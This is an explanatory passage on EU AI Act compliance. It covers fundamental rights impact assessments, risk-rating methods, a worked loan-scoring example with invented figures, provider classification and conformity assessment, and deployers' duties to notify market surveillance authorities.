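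Under Article 27(5), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, must write a questionnaire for deployers. The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the order of the list in Article 27(1).

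The template comes with a draft explanatory notice on which deployers must do a FRIA, when they must do it, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The last point matters to a bank that wants to know how far it can rely on the provider's work.

The Commission also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems and asked them to express interest by 4 December 2026. If too many volunteer, the AI Office may choose among them to balance areas of use, sizes of organisation and Member States. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission plans an online version that deployers can fill in directly.

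The template will make FRIAs easier to compare, and a bank that has only ever assessed data protection will know what to write about. It is less certain to help the bank decide whether to go ahead, because Article 27(1) does not require a judgement on the remaining risk, and a form that follows its structure might not require one either. A bank that wants to decide well should therefore choose a method for rating risk before it fills in the form.

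### Mantelero's note and the Catalan tool

Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, has shaped two of the available methods. The newer document is his *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (May 2026), a note for researchers applying for EU funding. It sets out a procedure for planning and scoping the assessment, then identifying, analysing and managing risks. It also covers the participation of affected people and works through a case study.

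*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating combines how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard it is to reverse. The method uses no numerical scores, and the assessor does not average the results across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination.

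Mantelero also explains why a data protection impact assessment is a poor substitute, even though the GDPR already requires it to cover other rights. Organisations that use one tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which obscures their reasoning about everything else. The bank, for example, might explain in detail how long it stores applicants' data but say little about whom it refuses.

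A high rating has no automatic consequence under the note. The note supports an ethics review, and according to its disclaimer, reviewers may assess very similar projects differently. It is not official EU guidance and cannot create obligations for a bank. Still, Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, and an annex lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection.

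The Catalan Data Protection Authority has turned a closely related method, its FRIA model, into software. It presented the model, developed by a working group led by Mantelero, in January 2025 and released the free program on 7 October 2026, as Rijo reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026). The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect and gives four ratings for each. The user then enters mitigation measures, and the program recalculates the remaining risk.

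The authority's combined form for data protection and fundamental rights, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, shows the order of the steps. The assessor rates probability and exposure to determine the likelihood of harm, then rates gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm to determine its severity. Likelihood and severity together give the overall impact, and further tables cover risk management. Early in the form, the assessor also considers whether the organisation could get the same results by less intrusive methods, though Article 27 does not require this.

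Meritxell Borràs, the head of the authority, expects an organisation facing a significant risk to find a way to "eliminate or minimize it", according to ARA's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*. A risk may still be high after it has been minimised, and somebody then has to decide whether to go ahead, which the program cannot do. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters, and that the organisation remains responsible for analysing them. An optimistic user could presumably get a high risk reported as low by entering a training course and a better rating.

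When the people at risk are a minority, such as group B, counting them as a share of all applicants makes exposure look small and may lower the bank's rating for discrimination. It is better to count the share of group B members whose loans the system will decide, which is almost all of them, because discrimination rules are meant to protect groups that are often small.

The Catalan authority tested its model on four real cases, and it says that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country use the model as a reference. According to the Politecnico, the cases showed that organisations can avoid long checklists. This is good evidence that people can use the method, but finding out whether they make better decisions with it would require following some of these systems after launch.

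### A method with numbers and a method built around the decision

Cosentini and colleagues designed their method, FRIAct, so that another assessor could reproduce its result. It starts with a questionnaire about the system's design, data, transparency and human oversight. Some answers block the assessment, for example that nobody can override the system or correct unfair behaviour. The other answers produce a general risk score, which the method converts to a scale of 1 to 100.

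The assessor then rates each right on scales of 1 to 10 and combines the ratings as follows:

Severity = (intensity of harm + effort of remediation) / 2

Impact = severity × probability

Final score = 0.3 × questionnaire score + 0.7 × impact

In FRIAct, the probability before launch is the estimated likelihood of harm. A right with a final score below 50 passes. From 50 to 75, the organisation must mitigate or monitor the risk and run the assessment again. At 75 or more, it must re-evaluate the system and cannot develop it as planned. Unlike Article 27, FRIAct therefore states a point at which the organisation has to stop.

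The thresholds are less strict than they look. A well-documented system with a questionnaire score of 30 passes even with a harm rated 8 for severity ("severe") and 7 for likelihood ("likely"). The impact is 56, so the final score is 9 + 39.2 = 48.2. If the questionnaire score is only 10, even the maximum impact of 100 gives a final score of 73, so the system can never reach the level that requires re-evaluation. Good documentation lowers the final score without reducing the harm to the people affected.

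Cosentini and colleagues say that the weights and thresholds are arbitrary and offer them as a starting point. Another organisation could give impact more weight or lower the pass mark, but it should do so before it sees the scores, because if it can adjust the formula afterwards, it can pass almost any system.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights take a different approach, arguing in ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) that a FRIA "must inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". ECNL's course for civil society groups, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, summarises their five-phase process. The organisation first plans the assessment. In the second phase, it identifies risks through scenarios, rates their severity and likelihood, and chooses mitigation measures. In the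 third, it decides whether to deploy, considering the remaining risks and proportionality, and publishes a summary. In the fourth, it monitors the system after launch. The fifth, consultation with affected people, takes place throughout.

In this process, a risk that the organisation cannot mitigate is a reason to delay the system or not use it. ECNL treats discussion of alternatives, including "no AI", as a sign of a strong FRIA, and reliance on the provider's assurances alone as a sign of a weak one. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report for a Spanish consumer federation, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) likewise insist that an organisation must always be able to halt or refuse deployment if the use crosses a red line or is disproportionate.

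These recommendations come from groups that campaign for stronger rights protection, and they go beyond the text of Article 27. ECNL and the Danish Institute also wrote mainly for public authorities. A bank could still adopt the decision phase with little extra work, because it will already have gathered most of the information.

| Method | How it rates the remaining risk | What follows from a high rating |
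|---|---|---|
| Mantelero's note for researchers | Four levels for each right, with no averaging across rights | Reviewers judge the project case by case |
| Catalan tool, as Rijo describes it | Four ratings for each right, recalculated after mitigation | The organisation mitigates the risk and analyses the result |
| FRIAct, by Cosentini and colleagues | A score for each right, with a common questionnaire score mixed in | Mitigation from 50, re-evaluation from 75 |
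| ECNL and the Danish Institute | Severity and likelihood, weighed together with proportionality | Delay or no deployment if mitigation fails |

### The loan example in figures

Suppose the bank receives 40,000 applications a year, 36,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. It tests the model alone, then the model with an officer reviewing refusals near the cut-off. It also estimates how its officers did before they had a model. The table gives the number of wrongful refusals, with the share of each group's applicants in brackets. The figures are invented.

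| Way of deciding | Group A | Group B | Total | Group B's rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 720 (2%) | 240 (6%) | 960 | 3 |
| Model with human review | 360 (1%) | 160 (4%) | 520 | 4 |
| Officers without the model | 1,080 (3%) | 120 (3%) | 1,200 | 1 |

Human review is a success when judged by total wrongful refusals, which fall from 960 to 520, or by 46 per cent. If each refusal is equally severe, expected risk falls by the same percentage. It would still fall if group B's refusals were given more weight, because both groups have fewer of them.

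A bank that assesses the right to non-discrimination separately sees that the officers' review widened the gap between the groups. Before the review, an applicant in group B was three times as likely as one in group A to be wrongly refused. Afterwards, the applicant was four times as likely, because the officers corrected half of the model's mistakes in group A but only a third of those in group B. Perhaps they found group B's documents harder to read, or trusted the model more when it refused these applicants. The total does not show that the safeguard works less well for group B.

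Even so, the ratio alone is a doubtful basis for rejecting human review. With review, the difference between the two rates fell from 4 percentage points to 3, and 80 people in group B who would have been wrongly refused now get their loans. Dropping the review would improve the ratio but leave both groups worse off. A right-by-right test therefore needs a sensible comparison as well as a separate rating for each right, and the bank should choose its measure before it sees the results.

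The most useful comparison is probably with the officers working without the model, because the bank would otherwise keep that procedure. Compared with the officers alone, the reviewed model prevents 720 wrongful refusals a year in group A and causes 40 more in group B, so the total falls by 57 per cent. The comparison would favour the old procedure only if the bank counted each refusal in group B as more than 18 times as serious as one in group A (720 divided by 40). But group B as a whole is worse off than before, and the objection from fundamental rights concerns this distribution of harm.

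On Mantelero's scale, the bank might rate the risk to consumer protection as low and the risk of discrimination as high. The ratings aren't averaged, so the bank still has to deal with the high risk of discrimination. FRIAct also scores each right separately but could produce a pass. For example, if the bank rates the intensity of the discrimination at 6, the effort of remediation at 4 and the likelihood at 8, the impact is 40. With a questionnaire score of 30, the final score is 37.

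After launch, the FRIAct score would drop further even if the refusals did not change. At that stage the method averages likelihood with an error figure, which is 10 minus the system's performance on a ten-point scale. A system with 95 per cent accuracy has an error figure of 0.5, so the probability falls from 8 to 4.25 and the final score from 37 to about 24. Overall accuracy mostly reflects group A, which makes up nine tenths of the applicants. Rating rights separately therefore protects a minority only if the ratings use figures for that minority.

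In practice the bank would not know these numbers exactly, because it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. To estimate how many would have, it can ask experienced officers to re-examine a random sample of refusals, or lend small amounts to some applicants below the cut-off and track repayment. It also needs to know who belongs to group B, and data protection law may restrict the collection of that information. With only 4,000 applicants in the group, an estimate from a small sample could easily be wrong by a percentage point or more. The FRIA should state this uncertainty, because a range of 3 to 5 per cent justifies less confidence than a single figure of 4 per cent.

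### Choosing among the possible decisions

The bank can deploy the system as planned if the remaining risks are small, or if it can justify them to the people who bear them. Given the figures above, it would struggle to justify them, because it would have to explain to group B why it should replace a procedure that treats both groups alike with one that wrongly refuses members of group B four times as often as other applicants.

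Deploying with conditions would make sense if the bank knows how to fix the review. If officers corrected half of the mistakes in group B, as they do in group A, its rate would fall to 3 per cent, or 120 people, the same as without the model. The bank could make this result a condition of launch. To match group A's 1 per cent, officers would have to correct 200 of the 240 mistakes, which may be unrealistic. It remains a matter of judgement whether 3 per cent is good enough when group A's rate is 1 per cent. If a different model or a better form could narrow the gap at modest cost, the bank would find it hard to justify leaving it.

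A pilot suits a bank that does not yet know enough to decide. The bank might start by running the model on past applications, which affects nobody's loan. But a trial on current applicants, even at a single branch, appears to be a first use within the meaning of Article 27(2), so the bank has to complete the FRIA first. A pilot also needs an end date and a result that would lead the bank to stop, or it can turn into full deployment without anyone deciding that it should.

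A redesign can change the model or the bank's own procedure. The bank can ask the software company for a version that makes fewer mistakes in group B. If the bank retrains the model itself, it may become the provider and take over the judgement on residual risk. Changing the procedure is often simpler. For example, the bank could send every refusal based on a short credit history to a specialist, or let applicants supply rent receipts. It should then repeat the measurements, because human review was also supposed to help, and it helped one group more than the other.

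The bank should not deploy the system if a serious harm remains that it can neither reduce nor justify. It then keeps its old procedure or looks for another product. In the example, not deploying means that 720 people a year in group A would continue to receive wrongful refusals that the system could have prevented. This is a good reason to try a redesign first, but a weak reason to deploy a system that harms group B. A bank that has already paid for the licence and announced the launch will find it much harder to back out, so the bank should do the FRIA before signing the purchase contract, or at least secure a right to withdraw.

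### Who signs and what goes on file

Article 27 places the duty on the deploying organisation but does not specify who must sign. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute, quoted by ECNL, looks for responsibility at the top level and for a team with human rights skills that may advise against deployment. At the bank, the signature should come from an executive who can stop the project, such as the board member responsible for lending. Because that person may also have loan volume targets, it would be prudent to require a second signature from the head of risk or compliance and to send any disagreement between the two to the full board.

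The assessors should not sign in the executive's place. Their job is to describe the risk as accurately as they can, and they will find it easier to report bad news if someone else decides what to do about it. The software company can confirm facts about its product, but it should not sign at all because it earns money if the bank goes ahead.

The file should allow an outsider to follow the decision years later. For the loan system it would contain at least:

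- the version of the system, the provider's instructions and the use that the bank approved;
- the criteria the bank chose, with the date on which it chose them;
- the error figures for each group before and after mitigation, and how uncertain they are;
- the alternatives it considered, including no AI, and why it rejected them;
- the remaining risk to each right and the reasons for accepting it;
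- each condition, with a responsible person and a deadline;
- the results that would make the bank suspend the system;
- any advice against deployment, and the answer to it.

The European Data Protection Board's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) puts the conclusion and decision at the end, after the residual risk and the data protection officer's advice. The FRIA file could follow the same order. Much of this goes beyond what Article 27(1) requires, but the bank will need it if an applicant complains or an authority asks why it went ahead.

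### When the bank must return to the assessment

The duty to carry out a FRIA applies to the first use of a system. Under Article 27(2), if the deployer later considers that any of the listed elements has changed or is no longer up to date, it must take the necessary steps to update the information. A change in any of the six elements can therefore lead to an update. For example, the bank might extend the system from personal loans to credit cards, receive twice as many applications after a merger, or open branches in an area with many recent immigrants. It might also discover a new pattern of errors, cut the time officers have for reviews, or close its appeals desk.

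The duty begins when the deployer "considers" that something has changed, which leaves much to the deployer's judgement. A bank that does not monitor its refusals may never conclude that anything has changed. It would do better to set triggers in advance, such as a wrongful refusal rate above 3 per cent in either group, a new version of the model or a 20 per cent rise in applications, and to schedule a yearly review in case none of these occurs.

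Article 27(2) requires the bank to update the information, but does not expressly require it to reconsider its decision. If the bank learns that group B's rate has risen from 4 to 7 per cent, it could correct the figure in the form and carry on. But the executive who signed accepted a rate of 4 per cent, so anyone who takes that decision seriously would reopen it. Replacing the system with another product is a new first use and requires a new FRIA, unless the bank can rely on the old one because the cases are similar. Article 27 does not specify when a series of model updates amounts to a different system.

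## What providers and deployers assess for themselves

By the time a bank writes its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for a loan-scoring system, the software company that provides the system has already decided whether it is high-risk and checked it against the Act's requirements. People call all three assessments "self-assessment", although each involves a different test. A company that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk will skip the check against the requirements, and its customers will probably skip their FRIAs.

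| Assessment | Who makes it | When | Test | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | Provider | Before the system goes on the market or into service | Whether the system has a listed use and, if so, whether an exception applies | Authorities on request; the public sees a short database entry if the provider relies on the exception |
| Conformity (Article 43) | Provider, in some cases with a notified body | Before the system goes on the market or into service, and again after a substantial modification | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including acceptable residual risk | Authorities on request, and the notified body if there is one |
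| FRIA (Article 27) | Certain deployers | Before first use | The deployer's own, since the Act sets no maximum risk | The market surveillance authority |

### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

An AI system with a use listed in Annex III is high-risk unless its provider can rely on the exception in Article 6(3). There is no such exception for Annex I products. The system must be intended to do one of four things, which the European Commission illustrates in its draft guidelines on Annex III:

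- (a) Perform a narrow procedural task. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for would qualify. Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" probably would not, because that is already a judgement on their value.
- (b) Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete. A system may flag contradictions in a finished report, but it may not propose a substantially different conclusion.
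- (c) Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An office could check whether its staff had treated similar benefit claims alike, but the system could not suggest outcomes for live cases.
- (d) Perform a preparatory task for an assessment. Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions would qualify, and recommending a decision on a particular claim would not.

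A system needs to meet only one of the conditions to be exempt. On the European Commission's reading, the provider does not also have to show that the system poses no significant risk, and the draft accepts that "certain risks might remain". The provider of a document sorter therefore does not have to estimate how often its product files a medical certificate in the wrong folder, or how that harms the claimant. One advantage is that a provider cannot escape the Act by arguing that its recruitment tool is unusually safe. But the type of task becomes a proxy for harm, and a clerical error can be serious if nobody notices it. The Commission tries to limit this problem by interpreting the conditions narrowly and insisting that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

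Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system, since human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems. Splitting a product into modules does not exempt it either. If one module extracts skills from CVs and another ranks the candidates, the Commission would assess them together. It would do the same for AI agents whose linked actions serve a listed purpose.

The exception never applies to systems that profile people. In the European Commission's view, grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those data to predict their behaviour is. The person profiled need not be the person whose case is being decided. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions, a task that condition (c) might allow, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Because the system profiles the recruiters,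 its provider cannot use the exception.

A provider must also establish whether its system has a listed use, which depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft on general principles, the intended purpose of a general-purpose tool includes high-risk uses if the instructions and sales material present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude those uses. For example, a chatbot company whose advertisements show a recruiter ranking applicants cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service.

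This reading could shift responsibility in the case of the bank manager who uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank loan applicants. If ranking applicants was already part of the chatbot's intended purpose, the bank has not changed that purpose, and the chatbot company rather than the bank might be the provider of a high-risk system.

The guidelines may still change. The Commission originally asked for comments by 23 June 2026 (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It later extended the deadline to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the guidelines and advises providers who depart from them to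 keep a file explaining why.

### The record behind an exemption

Article 6(4) requires a provider that relies on the exception to document its assessment. The European Commission expects the document to describe the system's intended purpose and the Annex III use it falls under, and to explain which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must show this document to a national authority on request, but Article 6(4) does not give deployers a right to see it.

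The provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database, most of which is open to the public. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration for exempt systems. Parliament and Council kept it, but the Digital Omnibus removed two items from the list of what the provider must enter (Annex VIII, section B). These were a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk (point 7) and the list of Member States in which the system was on the market, in service or otherwise available (point 9).

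The provider still enters its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition it relies on. A reader of the database can learn, for example, that a company considers its tool to perform a narrow procedural task, but not the company's reasons for thinking so.

Recital 22 of the Omnibus justifies the cut as a proportionate simplification and notes that authorities can still request the full assessment. The cut seems to save providers little work, because they must document their reasons anyway and would only have had to summarise them. Outsiders lose more, because a journalist or prospective customer cannot demand the assessment, and a national authority can no longer tell from the entry whether anyone offers the system in its country.

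### Internal control

A provider whose system is high-risk must carry out a conformity assessment. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, and no notified body takes part. Annex VI sets out what the provider does:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for matters such as design, testing and data handling, complies with Article 17.
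2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management.
3. It verifies that the design process and the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods.

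Under internal control, the software company checks its own judgement about residual risk. Suppose its risk team decided that a wrongful refusal rate below 3 per cent was acceptable. The company must then confirm that this judgement meets Article 9, and Annex VI allows the same people to do this. A careful company would use its internal auditors or hire outside ones, but nobody outside the company has to look at the documentation before the bank starts using the system.

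Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend notified-body review to systems in points 2 to 8 without new legislation, taking into account how well internal control prevents or minimises risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The European Union left this power in place when it amended the Act.

### When a notified body checks a biometric system

Under Article 43(1), the provider of a biometric system listed in point 1 of Annex III may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It has the same choice if it has applied common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute for standards.

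The provider must use a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it has not applied the standards in full, or if it has not applied available common specifications. It must also use one if the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, but only for the restricted part.

The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can demand further evidence or tests. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

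The Digital Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for these pre-market assessments when it also supervises the system, for example because the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must have notified bodies carry out the assessments on its behalf.

The quality management standard was still the only harmonised standard for high-risk AI on 21 October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Biometric providers cannot use that standard to qualify for self-assessment, because quality management falls under Article 17 and not under Articles 8 to 15. If the duties applied today, every provider of a high-risk face-recognition system would need a notified body.

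Outside review of biometric systems may be temporary, because it results from the standards being late. If the missing standards arrive before December 2027, providers that apply them in full will be able to choose between outside review and self-assessment, and many will presumably choose self-assessment because it is cheaper. The draft standard on risk management sets no limit on risk, so a company could follow it, set its own limit for false matches and approve its own system.

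### AI in regulated products

For AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. Under Article 43(3), as amended, this assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements and the provider's quality management system. The maker of an AI-assisted surgical robot follows one procedure for both laws.

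Some product laws, such as toy safety law, allow a manufacturer to assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. A toy manufacturer keeps this option when its product contains a high-risk AI system, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The amended article expressly provides that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. A product can therefore count as requiring outside assessment, which is part of the test for high-risk status, and still reach the market without it.

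Notified bodies that already work under a product law may also assess the AI if an authority has checked their independence and competence in AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for Annex I systems begin. If a system falls under both Annex I and Annex III, the product law's assessment procedure applies. For example, a medical device that recognises patients' emotions would go through the medical device procedure rather than the one for biometric systems.

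### What is left for the deployer

Article 27 requires three groups of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA): public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure. Public services include healthcare and education, so a private clinic or school may have to carry out a FRIA. Most other private companies do not have to, regardless of how high the risk is.

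Article 26 still requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, oversee and monitor the high-risk system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers that control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A deployer must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them.

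A company can do all this without recording whether it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Data protection law may require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but that is a separate duty with its own test.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a retail chain buys a tool that compares CVs with a job description and sorts candidates into "high fit" and "low fit". The European Commission gives almost the same example and classifies the tool as high-risk, even though recruiters can override the result. The provider assesses the tool's conformity through internal control. The retailer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but it must meet the deployer obligations in Article 26.

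A city council that buys the same tool must carry out a FRIA because it is a public body, although the risk to applicants may be identical at the two employers. A retailer that receives far more applications than the council could therefore do more harm with less scrutiny.

The European Commission would exempt some simpler tools, such as one that checks a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register, or one that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. (The draft classifies the database's work as a narrow procedural task but cites letter (d), which concerns preparatory tasks. The final version should correct this.) The database would probably lose its exemption if its search function began to rank candidates by suitability. A tool that candidates use to improve their own CVs falls outside the recruitment category because the employer does not control it.

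### A face-recognition system

If a football club wants to recognise banned fans, the classification of its system depends largely on where it puts the cameras. The system may count as remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. According to the European Commission, this category includes cameras in a stadium's walls or ceiling that identify offenders after an incident. It excludes a camera at the entrance that checks each visitor against a list of banned fans, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in, although both systems could run the same software and make the same false match.

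The boundary is hard to draw even within the draft. An automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is outside the category, but falls within it if the gate also searches a criminal database. Yet a scanner that checks visitors to an event in a city square against a terrorism watchlist is outside the category, provided the organisers announce the check and visitors stand in a marked zone. Travellers at the border gate also present themselves to a camera on purpose. The difference may be that they knowingly take part only in the passport check, not in the database search, but the Commission does not explain it.

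As long as the standards are missing, the provider of the ceiling cameras needs a notified body, an outside organisation, to examine the product. The club, as a private company, would normally not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so nobody would have to assess in writing how the cameras affect the rights of fans at this particular stadium.

A police force using the same system would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Under Article 26(10), it would also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority to run a targeted search for a suspect in recorded footage. It would not need this authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. The European Commission stresses that classifying a biometric system as high-risk does not make its use lawful, so the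 club and the police both need to check data protection law first.

### A document-sorting tool that its provider calls low-risk

A city's housing office buys a tool that sorts the papers attached to benefit claims. The provider has classified this as a narrow procedural task, registered the tool and carried out no conformity assessment. The classification is probably correct, because the European Commission accepts it for a similar tool that sorts visa papers into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, as long as that tool does not rank or hide documents or suggest next steps.

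A year later the provider adds a feature that labels papers "relevant" or "less relevant", and busy officers begin to open only those labelled "relevant". If the tool wrongly labels a claimant's proof of income "less relevant", the claimant may lose the benefit. The tool now influences decisions on eligibility for public assistance, which point 5(a) of Annex III covers, and it no longer performs a narrow procedural task.

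If the provider leaves its classification unchanged, neither the provider nor the city puts its safeguards in place. The city receives no Article 13 instructions with accuracy figures, and it sees no reason to assign trained staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs or tell claimants about it. As a public body, the city should have completed a FRIA and sent the results to the market surveillance authority, but it does neither. Neither organisation has judged whether the residual risk is acceptable, because both believe they do not have to.

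The provider's mistake probably does not change the tool's legal status. Article 6(3) exempts a system only if it meets the article's conditions, whatever the provider believes. If so, the city has had a deployer's duties since the update without knowing it. An authority can correct the classification under Article 80, but until then the city has little reason to doubt the provider.

The European Commission encourages deployers to look up exempt systems in the EU database before they buy. Since the Digital Omnibus, the database would show the city only the condition for exemption that the provider relies on. The city should therefore ask for the full assessment as part of the purchase contract, require notice of any new feature that labels or ranks documents, and compare the provider's description with what the city's officers do. If officers use the labels to decide what to read, the city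 should stop relying on the exemption and ask the provider to reclassify the tool.

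## When a deployer must notify the market surveillance authority

The housing office would have had to send the results of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the market surveillance authority even if its document-sorting tool had never mislabelled a document. Other duties to notify arise only when a deployer suspects an unacceptable risk or after something has gone wrong. A deployer may have several of these duties at once or none, and only a few situations require an authority's permission first.

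| Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must use wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployer within Article 27 plans to use an Annex III system | Assessment before first use, notification once the assessment is complete | Market surveillance authority | For the assessment, but not for a reply |
| The deployer has reason to think that the system may present an unacceptable risk (Article 26(5)) | Without undue delay | Provider or distributor, and market surveillance authority | Use must stop |
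| The deployer identifies a serious incident (Article 26(5)) | Immediately | Provider first, then importer or distributor and market surveillance authority | Not because of the incident alone |
| The deployer identifies a serious incident and cannot reach the provider (Article 73) | At most 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Not because of the incident alone |
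| Police use live biometric identification in public places (Article 5) | Each use, under national rules | Market surveillance authority and data protection authority | For authorisation, except in urgent cases |
| A deployer identifies people in recorded footage (Article 26(10)) | Once a year | Market surveillance authority and data protection authority | A targeted search needs authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours |
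| Someone needs a system before its conformity assessment is complete (Article 46) | Before the system goes on the market or into service | Market surveillance authority | For authorisation, except in emergencies |
| A provider tests a system on real people before marketing it (Article 60) | Before the test | Market surveillance authority | For approval, which 30 days of silence may supply |

### Who must notify whatever the risk

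Article 27(1) covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services because of the type of organisation they are. Read literally, it requires them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. A private clinic would therefore need a FRIA for a CV-screening tool, even though hiring staff is not healthcare.

Other deployers need a FRIA only when they use AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An online shop needs one if it uses AI to score customers before letting them pay in instalments. An ordinary commercial bank needs one for its loan-scoring system but not for its recruitment software. A car insurer does not need one for its pricing model.

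It is less clear which private companies provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples, and links such services to tasks in the public interest. That description fits a housing association better than a company that lets holiday flats, but many landlords fall between the two.

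The exclusion of critical infrastructure also depends on how the system is used. A municipal water company needs no FRIA for an AI safety component that controls the pressure in its pipes, but it does need one for software that ranks its job applicants. The company must still suspend its use of the pressure-control system and inform the authority if it has reason to think the system may present an unacceptable risk.

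Under Article 27(3), a deployer that has performed the assessment must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. This duty has no risk threshold, so a bank must notify whether it considers every risk negligible or has found a serious problem it cannot fix. The GDPR, by contrast, requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain.

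The deployer must finish the assessment before first use, but Article 27 does not expressly require it to notify the authority before launch and sets no waiting period between notification and launch. The European Commission also describes the assessment as a step before deployment and gives no deadline for sending the results. A bank could complete its assessment on Monday, start scoring applicants on Tuesday and notify the authority on Wednesday without clearly breaking the rule. The word "once" in Article 27 does suggest that the bank should not wait for months, and sending the form before launch avoids a dispute about timing.

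It is also unclear whether the deployer must notify again after updating a FRIA. Article 27(2) requires it to update outdated information, but the notification duty in Article 27(3) refers only to the assessment under paragraph 1. If wrongful refusals in one group of applicants double, the bank must correct its file, but the authority may be left with the old figure. A bank that notified only the original assessment would save little work and might later have to explain the omission to the authority.

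Under the one exemption in Article 27(3), deployers "may be exempt" from notifying if an authority has allowed a system into use under Article 46(1) before its conformity assessment is complete. The article does not specify who grants the exemption, though it is presumably the authority that issues the authorisation. The exemption covers only the notification, so the deployer still has to carry out the FRIA.

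### When a system presents a risk

Article 26(5) applies to deployers of all high-risk systems, including those that don't need a FRIA. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the duty to notify arises when a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may result in it "presenting a risk". The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

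Every high-risk system presents some risk in the everyday sense, but the legal definition is narrower. Article 79(1) takes it from Article 3(19) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. There, a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or another protected interest "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" in relation to its intended purpose or under its normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. For AI systems, Article 79(1) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

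A high risk may therefore be acceptable. Surgeons may reasonably use a robot that can kill a patient if the operation is necessary and the alternatives are no safer. A less dangerous system can be unacceptable if it does avoidable harm for little benefit. An example is a credit-scoring model that rejects reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood when an equally accurate model would not.

Article 3(19) does not specify who must consider the risk reasonable and acceptable. The provider has already judged the residual risk acceptable under Article 9(5), and under Article 26(5) the deployer must in effect watch for signs that this judgement was wrong or no longer holds. The deployer needs only a reason to think that the system may present such a risk, not proof that it does.

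The phrase "reason to consider" also seems to set an objective standard, unlike the word "considers" in Article 27(2). A bank has reason to consider its system unacceptable if it holds a report showing that the model refuses almost all applicants from one minority, whether or not a manager has read the report.

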